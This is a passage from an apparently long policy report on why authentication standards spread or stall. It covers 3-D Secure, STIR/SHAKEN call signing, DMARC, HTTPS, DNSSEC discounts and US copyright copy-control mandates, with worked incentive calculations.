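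In markets that require 3-D Secure, the fraud rate on 3-D Secure payments was three to six times lower than on card-not-present payments overall. In North America, it was nearly six times higher. Datos attributes this difference mainly to which payments merchants choose to send through 3-D Secure. Without a mandate, most merchants send only their riskiest purchases, because the guarantee is worth most for those. Issuers, who would bear the losses, decline more of these purchases, which gives merchants another reason not to send safe customers through the check.

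This is adverse selection, in which an offer to take over losses attracts the people who expect the largest ones. As a result, a purchase checked with 3-D Secure can look more suspicious to an issuer than one that was not. In the UK, by contrast, where the check is routine, Digital Transactions reports that issuers approved 90% to 96% of online payments with 3-D Secure and only 70% to 75% of those without it.

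Authentication now succeeds more often in North America. In data from Ravelin, which sells fraud-prevention services, 85% of North American attempts succeeded in the first seven months of 2025, up from 61% a year earlier. The European rate was 83%. These figures cover only payments that merchants chose to send for authentication, so they do not show that more US merchants have adopted the system. A 15% failure rate is still far above the 2.2% of lost sales at which the example shop starts to lose money, although criminals made some of the failed attempts.

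Some North American issuers told Datos that they would welcome a mandate from the government or the card networks. One Canadian bank executive agreed that mandates had worked elsewhere but did not expect one in North America.

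## Authenticating calls, email and websites: mandates, gatekeepers and subsidies

Card networks can use fraud losses to influence merchants because the networks' rules decide who bears them. No comparable rules cover scams that begin with a forged phone number, email address or web page, so the victim usually bears the loss. Governments and technology firms have therefore promoted authentication in these areas by other means. US law requires phone companies to sign calls, while Google and Yahoo set conditions for bulk email. Browser makers warned users about unencrypted websites, a non-profit gave away the certificates needed for encryption, and some national registries gave discounts for signed domain names.

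### How phone companies sign calls

Scammers can spoof, or falsify, their caller ID to appear to be calling from a victim's bank. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), requires phone companies to use STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards that lets them vouch for the number a caller displays. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), an FCC proposal for stricter rules, explains how companies sign calls to do this.

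The originating provider, which puts the call onto the network, creates a token containing the caller's number, the provider's identity and a statement of how much the provider knows about the caller. It signs the token and attaches it to the message that sets up the call. Other companies along the route pass the token on. The terminating provider, which serves the person receiving the call, checks the signature with a public key. It can then use the result to block suspicious calls or label them as spam.

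The provider's statement about the caller is called an attestation and has three levels:

- A, or full: the provider originated the call, knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number.
- B, or partial: the provider originated the call and knows the customer, but has not verified the right to use the number.
- C, or gateway: the provider has no relationship with the caller, for instance because the call came from abroad, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B.

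A phone provider vouches that a caller's number is genuine only when it gives the call an A. The grade doesn't measure the caller's honesty, so a scammer who rents a number under a verified account can properly receive an A.

A provider needs a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities before it can sign calls. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), decides who qualifies. STI-GA (2026) presents industry control as an advantage because companies can react quickly to new circumstances. But those companies also have to police firms that bring them business.

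### The TRACED Act mandate

Originating providers pay for signing systems, certificates and customer checks, but most of the benefit goes to people who receive calls and to businesses whose numbers scammers imitate. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that originating providers earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". A provider that checks its customers carefully may lose revenue by turning some away.

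The potential benefit is large. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), an earlier proposal on older phone networks, puts losses from robocall scams at up to $850 million a year. The estimated cost to the US economy, including wasted time and nuisance, was $13.5 billion in 2020.

Congress passed the TRACED Act in December 2019 and set a deadline of 30 June 2021 for providers to adopt STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks. The FCC gave small providers up to two more years, though it shortened the extension for those without their own network facilities because it considered them a likely source of illegal calls. The FCC later applied the requirement to companies that carry calls between other providers as well. Canada's own rule took effect on 30 November 2021, according to *Robocalls* (2026).

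The US mandate also requires providers to describe their anti-robocall measures in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, and other providers may accept calls only from companies listed there. Removal therefore shuts a company out of US phone networks, as the FCC (2026) notes in announcing a plan for stricter filings. The database held filings from 10,872 providers in April 2026. Providers must recertify every year, and the base penalty for false information is $10,000, according to Orrick's *FCC finalizes rule strengthening Robocall Mitigation Database filing requirements* (2026).

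### Signatures lost along the route

The best available series on signed calls comes from TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software and collects data from hundreds of phone companies. The FCC also cites its figures. In October 2024, 49% of calls arrived signed. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) reports 38.0%, the lowest share in 18 months. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports a record 54.8%, which means that almost half of calls still arrived unsigned more than five years after the deadline.

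Many of these calls may have started with a signature. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use the Internet Protocol (IP), and a call loses its token if any part of its route uses older equipment. Suppose a call crosses four networks and each has an 85% chance of using IP. The chance that the signature survives is

0.85⁴ ≈ 52%

even though every provider that can sign does so. The 85% is invented, but the calculation shows how a modest amount of old equipment can undo a lot of signing.

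Large carriers that connect directly to one another avoid much of this problem. TNS (2026), which sells call analytics, reports that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed and verified in 2025, compared with 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones.

Older phone networks cannot carry call signatures, so the TRACED Act gives providers that depend on those networks more time until a suitable method becomes reasonably available. Meanwhile, these providers must upgrade to IP or take part in developing an alternative. The exemption is reasonable for each company, but it reduces the value of other companies' investments. The FCC notes that an honest business whose calls lose their signatures may have its calls blocked or labelled as spam.

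The exemption also offers a way to escape scrutiny. In its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspects some providers of deliberately routing calls they have signed over old equipment to remove their identity from them. Trade groups told the FCC that scammers do the same to avoid blocking. Neither claim shows how common the practice is, and a provider may choose an old route because it is cheapest.

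One technical remedy is to send the token separately over the internet and match it to the call at the other end. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes this approach, which resembles C2PA's online store for manifests that platforms remove from files. Sending the token separately works only if the companies at both ends of the call can use the separate channel.

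### Unwanted calls with valid signatures

Many unwanted calls arrive with a valid signature. The TransNexus figures for August 2026 allow an estimate of how these calls divide among the three levels.

| Attestation | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among them | Robocalls per 1,000 calls received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 5.4 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 2.2 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 6.2 |

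The share of these signed robocalls that carried the highest attestation is therefore

5.4 / (5.4 + 2.2 + 6.2) ≈ 39%

The three levels cover 47.5% of calls, while TransNexus counts 54.8% as signed, so the estimate leaves out some signed calls. It also depends on software correctly identifying robocalls, and some robocalls are legal.

The robocall rate for calls with an A attestation was about one-fifth of the rate for C, so an A is useful as one input to a spam filter, but it is a poor guarantee for the person answering the phone.

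Companies and trade groups submitted other estimates to the FCC, based on different samples. Numeracle reported that 48% of illegal calls had an A. The American Bankers Association and other groups examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. That finding is more damaging to the standard than the robocall figures, because a call that illegally spoofs a bank's number should never receive an A. ZipDX, a conference-call company that campaigns against robocalls, reported that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65% of investigations that traced suspicious calls to their source.

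Honest providers can also make improper attestations. A business may get its phone number from one company and place calls through another, so the company signing the call cannot easily check who holds the number. A caller may also buy service through a reseller, in which case the originating provider knows the reseller but not the caller.

In early 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls displayed the number of a local political figure who was not involved. Lingo Telecom gave 3,978 of the calls an A-level attestation, relying on its customer's assurance about the numbers. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, who organised the calls, $6 million. It also proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo, then settled with the company.

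The signature did not protect voters, but it is designed to identify the company that vouched for the call, which gives a regulator someone to hold responsible even when the caller is hard to reach. However, the FCC told Congress in *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025) that neither it nor the attorney general collected any penalties in 2024 under the law on robocalls and spoofing.

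### Complaints since the deadline

*Robocalls* cites research into why STIR/SHAKEN has failed to reduce the number of robocalls. Total volume is a demanding test because the standard targets false numbers, and robocallers can switch to real ones. Complaints about spoofing measure the standard's effect more directly.

| FCC complaints | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
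| Spoofed caller ID | 57,075 | 31,594 | 29,180 | −49% |
| Robocalls and junk faxes | 46,189 | 31,042 | 33,137 | −28% |
| Sales calls to people on the Do Not Call list | 97,677 | 57,917 | 73,028 | −25% |

Spoofing complaints fell about twice as fast as the other two kinds, and kept falling in 2024 when the others rose. This is the pattern to expect if signing made spoofing less attractive and displaced unwanted callers to numbers they could legitimately use.

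The comparison cannot show that signing caused the fall. The FCC tightened other rules over the same period, and phone companies improved their blocking software. One complaint can also count in several rows, and people who receive a spoofed call often do not realise the number is false.

### The FCC's response in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the FCC proposed extending call authentication to older, non-IP networks. Their operators would have two years to upgrade to IP or adopt another way of authenticating calls, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*.

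A separate final rule with the same title, the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), took effect in September 2025. It lets a provider hire another company to do the technical work of signing calls, but the provider must decide the attestation level itself and use its own certificate, so it can no longer sign calls under a contractor's name. The share of signed calls began to recover after that month, but upgrades to IP networks could also explain the recovery.

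The May 2026 proposal goes much further. It would:

- require each provider to investigate the companies that send it calls, monitor their traffic and act on signs of abuse
- write the three attestation levels into law, with specific checks for each
- ban providers from deliberately choosing a route that removes signatures when they could use one that keeps them
- require intermediate providers to sign unsigned calls they receive from older networks
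- require providers to block unsigned calls that reach them directly over IP

The proposed blocking rule deals with the bootstrapping problem by requiring signatures only on calls that arrive over IP. This is more practical than blocking every unsigned call, which would cut off almost half of all traffic, because the senders of IP calls have the means to sign them. The proposal exempts emergency calls, calls from older networks and calls entering directly from abroad.

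The FCC acknowledges that dishonest providers might respond by connecting only through old equipment, so the blocking rule probably needs the ban on deliberate rerouting to work. But intent is hard to prove, and the FCC asks whether it should apply strict liability instead. It also asks whether to protect calls with an A attestation from blocking and spam labels once attestations are reliable enough. This would reward honest signing but also make a false A more valuable.

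Requiring providers to investigate upstream companies makes sense because a small number of them seem to carry most of the illegal traffic. In ZipDX's sample, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of illegal calls. Providers have often kept accepting calls from such companies after repeated warnings.

Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*, reported that the FCC voted in November 2026 to deny several Chinese telecom firms direct access to US phone numbers. Other internet phone providers will need new national-security certifications to get or keep such access, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. These rules address a weakness that signatures cannot fix, because a caller with a properly assigned number does not need to spoof one.

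### Email before the 2024 sender rules

The sender address displayed in an email program is also easy to forge. A bank or other domain owner can use two standards to help mail providers detect forgeries. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lists the servers that may send the domain's mail, and DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a signature to each message. But as long as many senders don't use DKIM, a missing signature does not prove that a message is forged.

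A third standard, DMARC, helps resolve this. The domain's owner publishes a policy on how mail providers should handle messages that fail the checks. The policy can be "none", which requests no action, "quarantine", which usually sends the message to spam, or "reject". DMARC also checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the domain in the sender address the recipient sees. Ozment and Schechter recommended a public record of who authenticates their messages, which DMARC in effect provides.

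The domain owner has to find every service that sends its mail, such as newsletter and payroll companies, and set each one up correctly. Under a strict policy, a mistake can keep genuine messages from reaching recipients. The owner gets some protection for its name, but recipients get most of the protection from fraud.

Few domain owners adopted DMARC voluntarily. Earlier measurements collected in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) show that 0.5% of the million most popular domains used it in 2014 and 5.1% in 2018. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) identified a bootstrapping problem in adoption and suggested that governments or large email providers could require sensitive domains, such as those of banks, to adopt anti-spoofing standards.

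A 2017 US government directive required federal agencies to adopt DMARC within a year and to move to the "reject" policy. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% in 18 months, and eventually passed 99%. The government was giving orders to its own agencies, though, which is easier than regulating thousands of private companies.

### The Google and Yahoo conditions

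In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending at least 5,000 messages a day to their users would need SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The requirements took effect during the first half of 2024, and Microsoft introduced similar ones in May 2025. Senders that do not comply risk having their messages rejected or sent to spam. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) explains that a DMARC policy of "none" is enough to satisfy all three companies.

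These companies can impose conditions because so many recipients use their services. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin (2026) found that Google and Microsoft receive the mail for 38.6% of the popular domains that accept email. A business can hardly risk losing contact with that many recipients. The mailbox companies also benefit from less spam, while senders do most of the work required.

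DMARC adoption rose quickly. In *One month of Google and Yahoo's new requirements for bulk senders*, Warren (2024), who works for the email security vendor Red Sift, counted nearly 800,000 new DMARC records worldwide in the first two months of 2024. Berezin's independent count also shows a clear jump after the conditions were introduced. By July 2026, 458,467 of the million most popular domains had a DMARC record.

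Some of that growth would have happened anyway. APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) describes a scan of 280 million domains, which found that DMARC use had grown by about 30% in a year. The research appeared at a 2024 conference, so most or all of that increase probably came before the new conditions. Still, fewer than 6% of the domains scanned used DMARC. Adoption was much higher among popular domains, and many of the others may send no mail.

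Most domains did only what the conditions required. In July 2026, just 46.9% of the popular domains with a DMARC record told mail providers to quarantine or reject all messages that failed the checks. The share of the top million with real protection was therefore

458,467 × 0.469 / 1,000,000 ≈ 21.5%

About a fifth of the records contained only the policy "none", without an address for receiving reports about forged mail. Such records meet the mailbox companies' requirements but do nothing for recipients. *The Rise of DMARC Adoption* (2024), by the security company dmarcian, likewise found that the vast majority of domains that joined during the surge had stayed at "none".

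A weak initial requirement can be sensible because domain owners need time to find mistakes before they start blocking mail. Länge and colleagues recommend starting with "none" and reports, then moving to "reject". They found that domains gradually adopted more effective settings over the eight months of their study. But without a later deadline, many owners have no reason to finish the move. Google began rejecting more non-compliant mail in November 2025, according to DMARCguard, a vendor that quotes Google's guidance, but it did not raise the minimum policy.

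The conditions may have helped recipients in other ways, since SPF and DKIM give spam filters better information even when the DMARC policy is weak. AutoSPF's *Google & Yahoo's Bulk Sender Mandate*, a vendor's blog post, repeats a figure of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail in 2024, a fall of 65%. That figure measures compliance and does not show how much fraud fell, since criminals can still authenticate mail from domains they own.

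### Web encryption

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right domain. A site needs a certificate, which owners once usually had to buy and renew by hand. The owner paid, while visitors gained protection against anyone who might read or alter their traffic.

In August 2014, Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results to promote HTTPS. It described the ranking signal as lightweight and said it affected fewer than 1% of searches. The direct incentive was therefore small, although some site owners may have expected Google to strengthen it.

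Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates were free, and its software could obtain and renew them automatically, so hosting companies could switch on HTTPS for all their customers at once. WordPress.com did so in 2016, without requiring each blogger to decide whether to use encryption.

Google's Chrome browser began showing a "Not secure" warning in January 2017 on unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or payment-card details. In July 2018 it extended the warning to all unencrypted pages. A site that remained unencrypted now risked alarming its visitors, even if no attacker ever interfered with its traffic.

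In Mozilla's Firefox data, encrypted connections rose from 46% of page loads at the start of 2017 to 67% at the end of that year, 77% at the end of 2018 and 81% in early 2020. The three levers overlapped, so their separate effects cannot be measured from these totals. Large sites also had their own reasons to encrypt, especially after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance.

Chrome's first warning provides the clearest evidence of a single measure's effect because it applied only to unencrypted pages with password or card forms. Within a few months, Google reported a 23% fall in the share of desktop page visits that went to those pages. Some of the pages would have switched to encryption anyway, so the figure is probably an upper limit on the warning's early effect. There is no comparable test of the search signal.

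Free certificates and warnings probably strengthened each other. In terms of the adoption threshold from the chip-card game, a free certificate lowered the cost of adopting, while a warning made staying out worse. Warnings without free certificates would have burdened small sites more, and many owners would have had little reason to install even a free certificate if visitors never noticed whether a site had one.

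Certificates have the same limit as call signatures. They show that a site controls its domain name, so a phishing site can get one too. But many users took the browser's padlock to mean that a site was trustworthy. In Google's 2021 research, only 11% of participants understood exactly what the padlock meant, and Chrome replaced the symbol in 2023.

### Discounts for signed domain names

The domain name system (DNS) translates a web address into the numerical address of a server. An attacker who plants a false answer can send visitors to the wrong server. DNSSEC prevents this by adding signatures that a visitor's DNS service can check.

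Three parties have to cooperate for the signatures to be useful. The domain's operator signs its records, the registrar that sells the domain to its owner passes a fingerprint of the signing key to the registry, and the registry, which runs the ending, such as .nl, publishes the fingerprint. If the registrar does not pass it on, the signatures cannot be verified.

Many registrars did not offer this service. *Overcoming DNSSEC Islands of Security* (2025) cites a study in which only 11 of the 20 largest registrars supported DNSSEC, and three of those 11 accepted the fingerprint by insecure email. *Domain Name System Security and Privacy* (2020) reports that only three of the 25 most popular registrars were also among the 25 with the fullest DNSSEC deployment.

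DNSSEC also creates problems for operators. *Take up DNSSEC When Needed* (2016) cites measurements showing that DNSSEC slowed servers. An error in the signatures can also make a website unreachable. Visitors gain nothing unless their DNS service checks the signatures, and they seldom notice whether it does.

Some European registries made signing cheaper. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found these shares of signed names at four registries that offered both price incentives and technical support:

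| Domain ending | Country | Signed names |
|---|---|---|
| .cz | Czech Republic | 59% |
| .se | Sweden | 55% |
| .nl | Netherlands | 51% |
| .sk | Slovakia | 48% |

Only about 4% of domains in the study's worldwide sample (9.4 million of 227 million) had all the necessary records. *Security of Alerting Authorities in the WWW* (2020) cites an earlier study that found rates of 0.6% for .com and 1.0% for .org, neither of which had comparable discounts.

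Even a small discount can matter to a registrar because it applies to many domains. Suppose a registry takes €0.25 a year off the price of each signed name. A registrar with 400,000 names would save

400,000 × €0.25 = €100,000

a year, which could pay for software that signs all of them automatically. An owner with one domain would hardly change anything for 25 cents. The amounts are hypothetical, but they show why paying an intermediary can work better than trying to persuade its customers.

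The gap between 4% and roughly 50% is large, but it does not measure the effect of the discounts alone. The registries that offered them also provided technical help, and a registry willing to pay for DNSSEC may promote it in other ways. Local registrars may also have been more willing to cooperate.

Adoption under a mandate was lower in one US sample. *Security of Alerting Authorities in the WWW* examined the websites of organisations that issue emergency alerts. Fewer than 10% of those with .gov names supported DNSSEC, although the paper describes signing as mandatory for .gov names. In another sample, of selected government organisations, about 90% did. This may be because the original US order addressed federal agencies, while most alerting authorities are state or local bodies.

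### Cost and visibility compared

Mandates, gatekeepers and subsidies worked best where outsiders could see who had failed to adopt the standard. A browser can identify an unencrypted site immediately, and anyone can look up a domain's DMARC policy. But a phone company that receives an unsigned call over an old network often cannot tell whether the originating provider failed to sign it or another company lost the signature. Provenance marks present a similar problem when platforms strip them from uploads, because a missing mark may have been removed or never added.

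Gatekeepers have to enforce a strong requirement as well as be able to check it. Google and Yahoo could easily have checked for strict DMARC policies but required only a DMARC record. DNSSEC is also easy to check with the right software, but browsers did not warn visitors about unsigned domain names, so their owners faced no penalty.

| Standard | Lever | Adopter's main cost | Visibility of non-compliance | Result |
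|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIR/SHAKEN | US mandate, with removal from phone networks as a sanction | Signing systems, customer checks and lost traffic | Low when a route includes older networks | 54.8% of calls arrived signed in August 2026, but many signed calls were unwanted |
| DMARC, US federal agencies | Mandate to reject forged mail | Finding every legitimate sender and avoiding lost mail | High, because policies are public | Adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% in 18 months |
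| DMARC, bulk senders | Gatekeeper condition | Little for a minimal record; much more for a strict policy | High, because policies are public | About 46% of popular domains had a record by July 2026, and 21.5% enforced a policy |
| HTTPS | Browser warnings, free certificates and a small search advantage | Certificates and set-up, much cheaper after 2015 | Very high, because the browser warns visitors | Encrypted page loads rose from 46% at the start of 2017 to 81% in early 2020 |
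| DNSSEC | Registry discounts and technical support | Set-up, key management and the risk of outages | Low for visitors, high for anyone who runs a check | 48% to 59% of names signed at four registries with discounts, against about 4% in a worldwide sample |

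## Copy-control marks and conditional immunity in copyright law

Before generative AI, Congress tried to make companies carry or obey hidden marks in music and films. In the 1990s it required makers of digital audio recorders and video recorders to build in particular copy controls. It also gave online services immunity from damages for their users' copyright infringement. One condition was that they accommodate any copy-protection standard the industry later agreed on. Recorder makers had to comply whether or not they agreed, but by the end of 2022 the industry had not agreed on a standard for online services.

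### Digital audio recorders

A digital copy of a song sounds as good as the original, so people can make copies of copies without losing quality. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 limited this by requiring consumer digital audio recorders to include the Serial Copy Management System. The system uses a mark in the digital signal to show whether the music is under copyright and whether the recording is an original or a copy. A compliant recorder will copy an original but not a copy.

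The Act, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media*, also lets manufacturers use an equivalent system that exchanges the same information, or any other system the Secretary of Commerce has certified. A manufacturer that used none of these risked damages of up to $2,500 per device, far more than most recorders cost. Manufacturers also had to pay copyright holders a royalty on each recorder, normally between $1 and $8, set at 2% of their selling price. In return, nobody could sue manufacturers for infringement for selling recorders, or consumers for using them to copy music noncommercially. As worded, this immunity does not depend on including the copy control, so it was not a safe harbour.

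Record companies did not have to mark their recordings, but any marks they used had to be accurate. A false mark could cost them up to $25 per recording.

Makers of consumer digital tape and MiniDisc recorders built the system into their machines. But people increasingly copied music on personal computers, which the Act did not cover because their makers did not design or market them mainly for copying music. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a portable player that took MP3 files from a computer. The record companies' trade association sued, alleging that the Rio lacked the required copy control, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

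In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999), the appeals court ruled for Diamond because its Rio player could not record directly from the internet or from digital media such as CDs, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Diamond wins MP3 court victory*. The Rio copied from a computer's hard drive, which also holds programs, and the Act's definition of a digital musical recording excludes objects that contain programs. Another court later applied the same exclusion to music on hard drives in cars, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *I'm in love with my car and the digital audio recording device* reports.

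Under the Act, the Commerce Secretary could certify new copy controls as technology improved but could not extend the mandate to new kinds of device, and it was the devices that changed.

### Video recorders

Section 1201(k) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, named one technology and allowed no substitute. Starting 18 months after the Act passed, new VHS recorders sold in the US had to respond to "automatic gain control copy control technology", which belonged to Macrovision. Video recorders contain a circuit that adjusts the strength of the incoming signal. Macrovision's process added pulses to a part of the signal that televisions do not display, so a film looked normal on a television. But the pulses caused the recorder's circuit to adjust the signal incorrectly, and copies came out badly distorted.

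Most recorders already reacted this way because of how their circuits worked. In a 1997 brochure, Macrovision, which had an interest in a high figure, put the share at about 95%. Few manufacturers had to add anything, and the law mainly stopped them from designing recorders that ignored the pulses. From the day the Act passed, they also could not change an existing model to stop it responding. By contrast, upload software often discards signed provenance metadata unless the platform changes the software.

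The statute, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, also restricts the companies that apply the mark. They may use it to block copying of pay-per-view programmes and films sold on tape or disc. On subscription channels they may block only copies of copies, and on free broadcasts they may not block any copying. The statute exempted rare formats at first. Beta recorders, for example, did not have to comply until US sales reached 1,000 in a year.

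Ernest Hollings chaired the Senate Commerce Committee's February 2002 hearing, *Protecting Content in a Digital Age* (2006). He recalled that the industry had agreed on Macrovision's standard before Congress made it law. By 2002, talks on a digital equivalent had gone on for years without success, and Hollings blamed both sides. Some technology companies sold their own copy-protection systems, which a single standard would replace, and others profited from equipment that made piracy possible. Hollings planned a bill that would give the industries a deadline to agree and have the government's engineers step in if they missed it, but Congress never passed such a bill.

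Another industry group did agree on a mark for digital television, the broadcast flag. According to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the group could not agree on the compliance and robustness rules, which would define how devices had to respond to the flag and how well they had to resist tampering. The FCC mandated the flag in 2003, but a federal court struck down the mandate in 2005 because Congress had not given the agency that power.

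Section 1201(k) applied only to analogue recorders, and viewers moved to digital recorders and then to streaming. Macrovision, by then renamed Rovi, reported a "continuing decline" in its analogue copy-protection revenue in *Company reports better-than-expected results* for 2014. The next year, Rovi gave this decline as the main reason its total revenue had fallen from $542.3 million to $526.3 million. The technology was thus still earning money more than 15 years after the law passed, although some of that money came from other products, such as DVD players, that applied the protection to their output.

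### Section 512(i) and its unnamed standard

The DMCA took a different approach to online services. Section 512 protects them from paying damages when their users infringe copyright, provided they meet certain conditions. Under section 512(i), a service must have a policy of terminating repeat infringers, and must accommodate and not interfere with "standard technical measures". These are measures that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. To qualify, a measure must:

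- have been developed through a fair, open and voluntary process across several industries, with a "broad consensus" between copyright owners and online services
- be available to anyone on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms
- not impose substantial costs on service providers or substantial burdens on their systems

In a letter to two senators, the U.S. Copyright Office (2022) repeated its 2020 finding that "not a single technology" had ever received this status. The office had received 57 comments. A few commenters argued that some existing tools already qualified, such as fingerprinting, which compares uploads with a database of known works, but most thought nothing did.

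This condition of the safe harbour has therefore had no practical effect. If the industry had recognised signed metadata as a standard technical measure, a platform that stripped it from uploads might have risked its immunity in copyright cases. The Copyright Office reads the duty to "accommodate" such measures narrowly, as requiring platforms to make it possible for copyright owners to use them and not to hinder that use. On that reading, a platform would not have to add or display marks itself, but routinely deleting them would be hard to defend.

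### Reasons to withhold agreement

Services already have immunity, so recognising a measure would only give them another way to lose it. Several rights holders' groups told the Copyright Office that services therefore gain by not joining the consensus the law requires. Copyright Alliance (2022), which represents copyright owners, said services had "refused to come to the table".

A simple calculation shows how strong this motive can be. Suppose accommodating a measure costs a service c and brings it a benefit b, for instance through less infringement to deal with. Its immunity is worth L, and there is a probability q that it will lose the immunity by failing to accommodate the measure properly. This could happen by accident. One company warned the Copyright Office that a service might change its programming interface and unintentionally make another firm's tool unusable. The service gains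 from recognition only if

b > c + qL

If b is 1, c is 2, q is 5% and L is 100, the right side is 7. Industry recognition of the measure would then leave the service 6 worse off, so it withholds agreement. If the industry recognised the measure anyway, the service would comply and accept that loss to keep immunity worth 100. If L rose to 200, recognition would leave the service 11 worse off, so a more valuable immunity makes agreement less likely. In the chip-card game, by contrast, a larger fraud loss gave merchants more reason to buy terminals, because the card networks had chosen the standard and set the date without needing merchants' consent.

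The numbers are invented, and no single service can block a broad consensus alone. But if most services face similar payoffs, few will volunteer.

Other parties also have reasons not to support a common standard. A service that has built its own copyright-detection tool may want to keep it private or license it on restrictive terms, but recognition would require it to be open to everyone. Large rights holders can often negotiate access to such tools, sometimes with a share of the revenue, so they need a common standard less than small creators do. The film studios' association worried that a prescribed measure could become a "lowest common denominator" that lowered expectations for services already doing more. Some independent creators, who would seem to benefit most from open access, feared that more automated tools would wrongly flag more of their work.

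Amazon, Google and other companies gave the Copyright Office a different explanation, saying that the internet had become too varied for common measures and that voluntary tools had made them unnecessary. Both explanations could be true, because good private tools also reduce the pressure to agree on common measures. The evidence is mostly comments from interested parties, which are not enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

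Congress had cited the DVD as a model for such agreements. The Copyright Office notes that film companies owned major patents on DVD players, which forced other companies to negotiate. Rights holders had no comparable leverage over online services, which may help explain why the two sides reached no such agreement.

### Proposals to repair section 512(i)

The Copyright Office recommended three changes to the law in 2022. Congress would:

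- say that a "broad consensus" means substantial agreement, not unanimity, and only among the industries a measure directly affects
- let the industry designate an existing measure as standard, even if one company originally developed it
- list factors for judging whether a measure's costs are substantial, such as how much infringement takes place on a service

The first change would, for example, stop photographers from holding up a measure that applies only to sound recordings. The third would spare services with little infringement, much as the chip-card shift let low-risk shops keep their old terminals. But a measure would still need broad support from the services it affected, so these changes do little about the main reason to withhold agreement. The Copyright Office notes that groups of stakeholders could still block a measure.

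The SMART Copyright Act, pending in Congress in 2022, would have removed that power. Every three years, the Copyright Office would have run a rulemaking to designate measures that services had to accommodate. ICLE, a think tank, called the bill a promising framework despite ambiguities in its text. The Copyright Office did not want the job, saying that it lacked the staff and technical expertise and doubted that any government process could keep up with the technology. Critics added that small companies could not afford to take part, and that a small company that missed a rulemaking would have to wait for the next. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2023.

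A few commenters suggested a lighter penalty than losing the safe harbour, or a reward for cooperating. In the example above, replacing the loss of 100 with a fine of 10 would cut the expected cost of recognition from 7 to 2.5. This still exceeds the benefit of 1, so the service would agree only if the reward were more than 1.5. The Copyright Office was open to the idea but received no concrete proposal.

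### Removing ownership information

Section 1202 of the DMCA applies even without an agreed standard. It protects "copyright management information", which includes a work's title, the names of its author and owner, the terms for using it, and numbers or links that lead to such information. A photographer's name in a file's metadata would qualify. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 per violation even if the owner proves no financial loss, so a platform that stripped names from a million photographs might seem to owe billions of dollars.

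The law's knowledge requirements make that unlikely. To win damages over a removal, the owner must show that the platform:

- removed or altered the information intentionally and without permission
- knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that doing so would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal copyright infringement

Software that discards metadata from every upload to save space may meet the first requirement, since someone chose to configure it that way. The second is harder to prove, because the platform can say that it wanted smaller files and had no particular infringement in mind. Platforms therefore have little reason under this wording to preserve metadata in general, though one that ignored evidence of infringement would have a weaker defense.

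The same difficulty arises when developers train AI models. In *The Paper Trail* (Bulger, Gonzalez Thomas and colleagues, 2024), a panel discussion on attribution, Gonzalez Thomas said that training on large datasets strips out the metadata that could link an output to its sources. Gonzalez Thomas co-founded a company that sells a way to restore such links. A copyright owner who sued under section 1202 would still have to connect the lost metadata to infringement.

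Section 1202 is even less suited to AI provenance marks. A statement that AI made a picture is not in itself ownership information, although the same manifest may also name an author. US copyright also requires a human author, so a wholly AI-generated picture usually has no copyright to infringe. Someone who strips the mark to pass the picture off as a news photograph deceives viewers but may not be concealing any infringement.

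Supplying false information is even harder to punish, because the person must both know that it is false and intend to aid or conceal infringement. A forged mark that makes a genuine photograph look synthetic would normally fall outside the rule, because the forger wants to discredit the picture, not copy it.

### Choosing a standard for provenance marks

Companies would know exactly what to build if a law named C2PA's standard or a particular watermark. Section 1201(k) even defined a successful test, in which the recorder either refused to record or produced a visibly distorted copy. But naming a technology can favour its owner. Macrovision welcomed the DMCA for recognising its product as the industry standard, in a statement carried by DVD Review's *Macrovision copy protection to become industry standard*. C2PA's specification is royalty-free, which lessens this concern, but the firms that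 help decide whose signatures are accepted would still gain influence.

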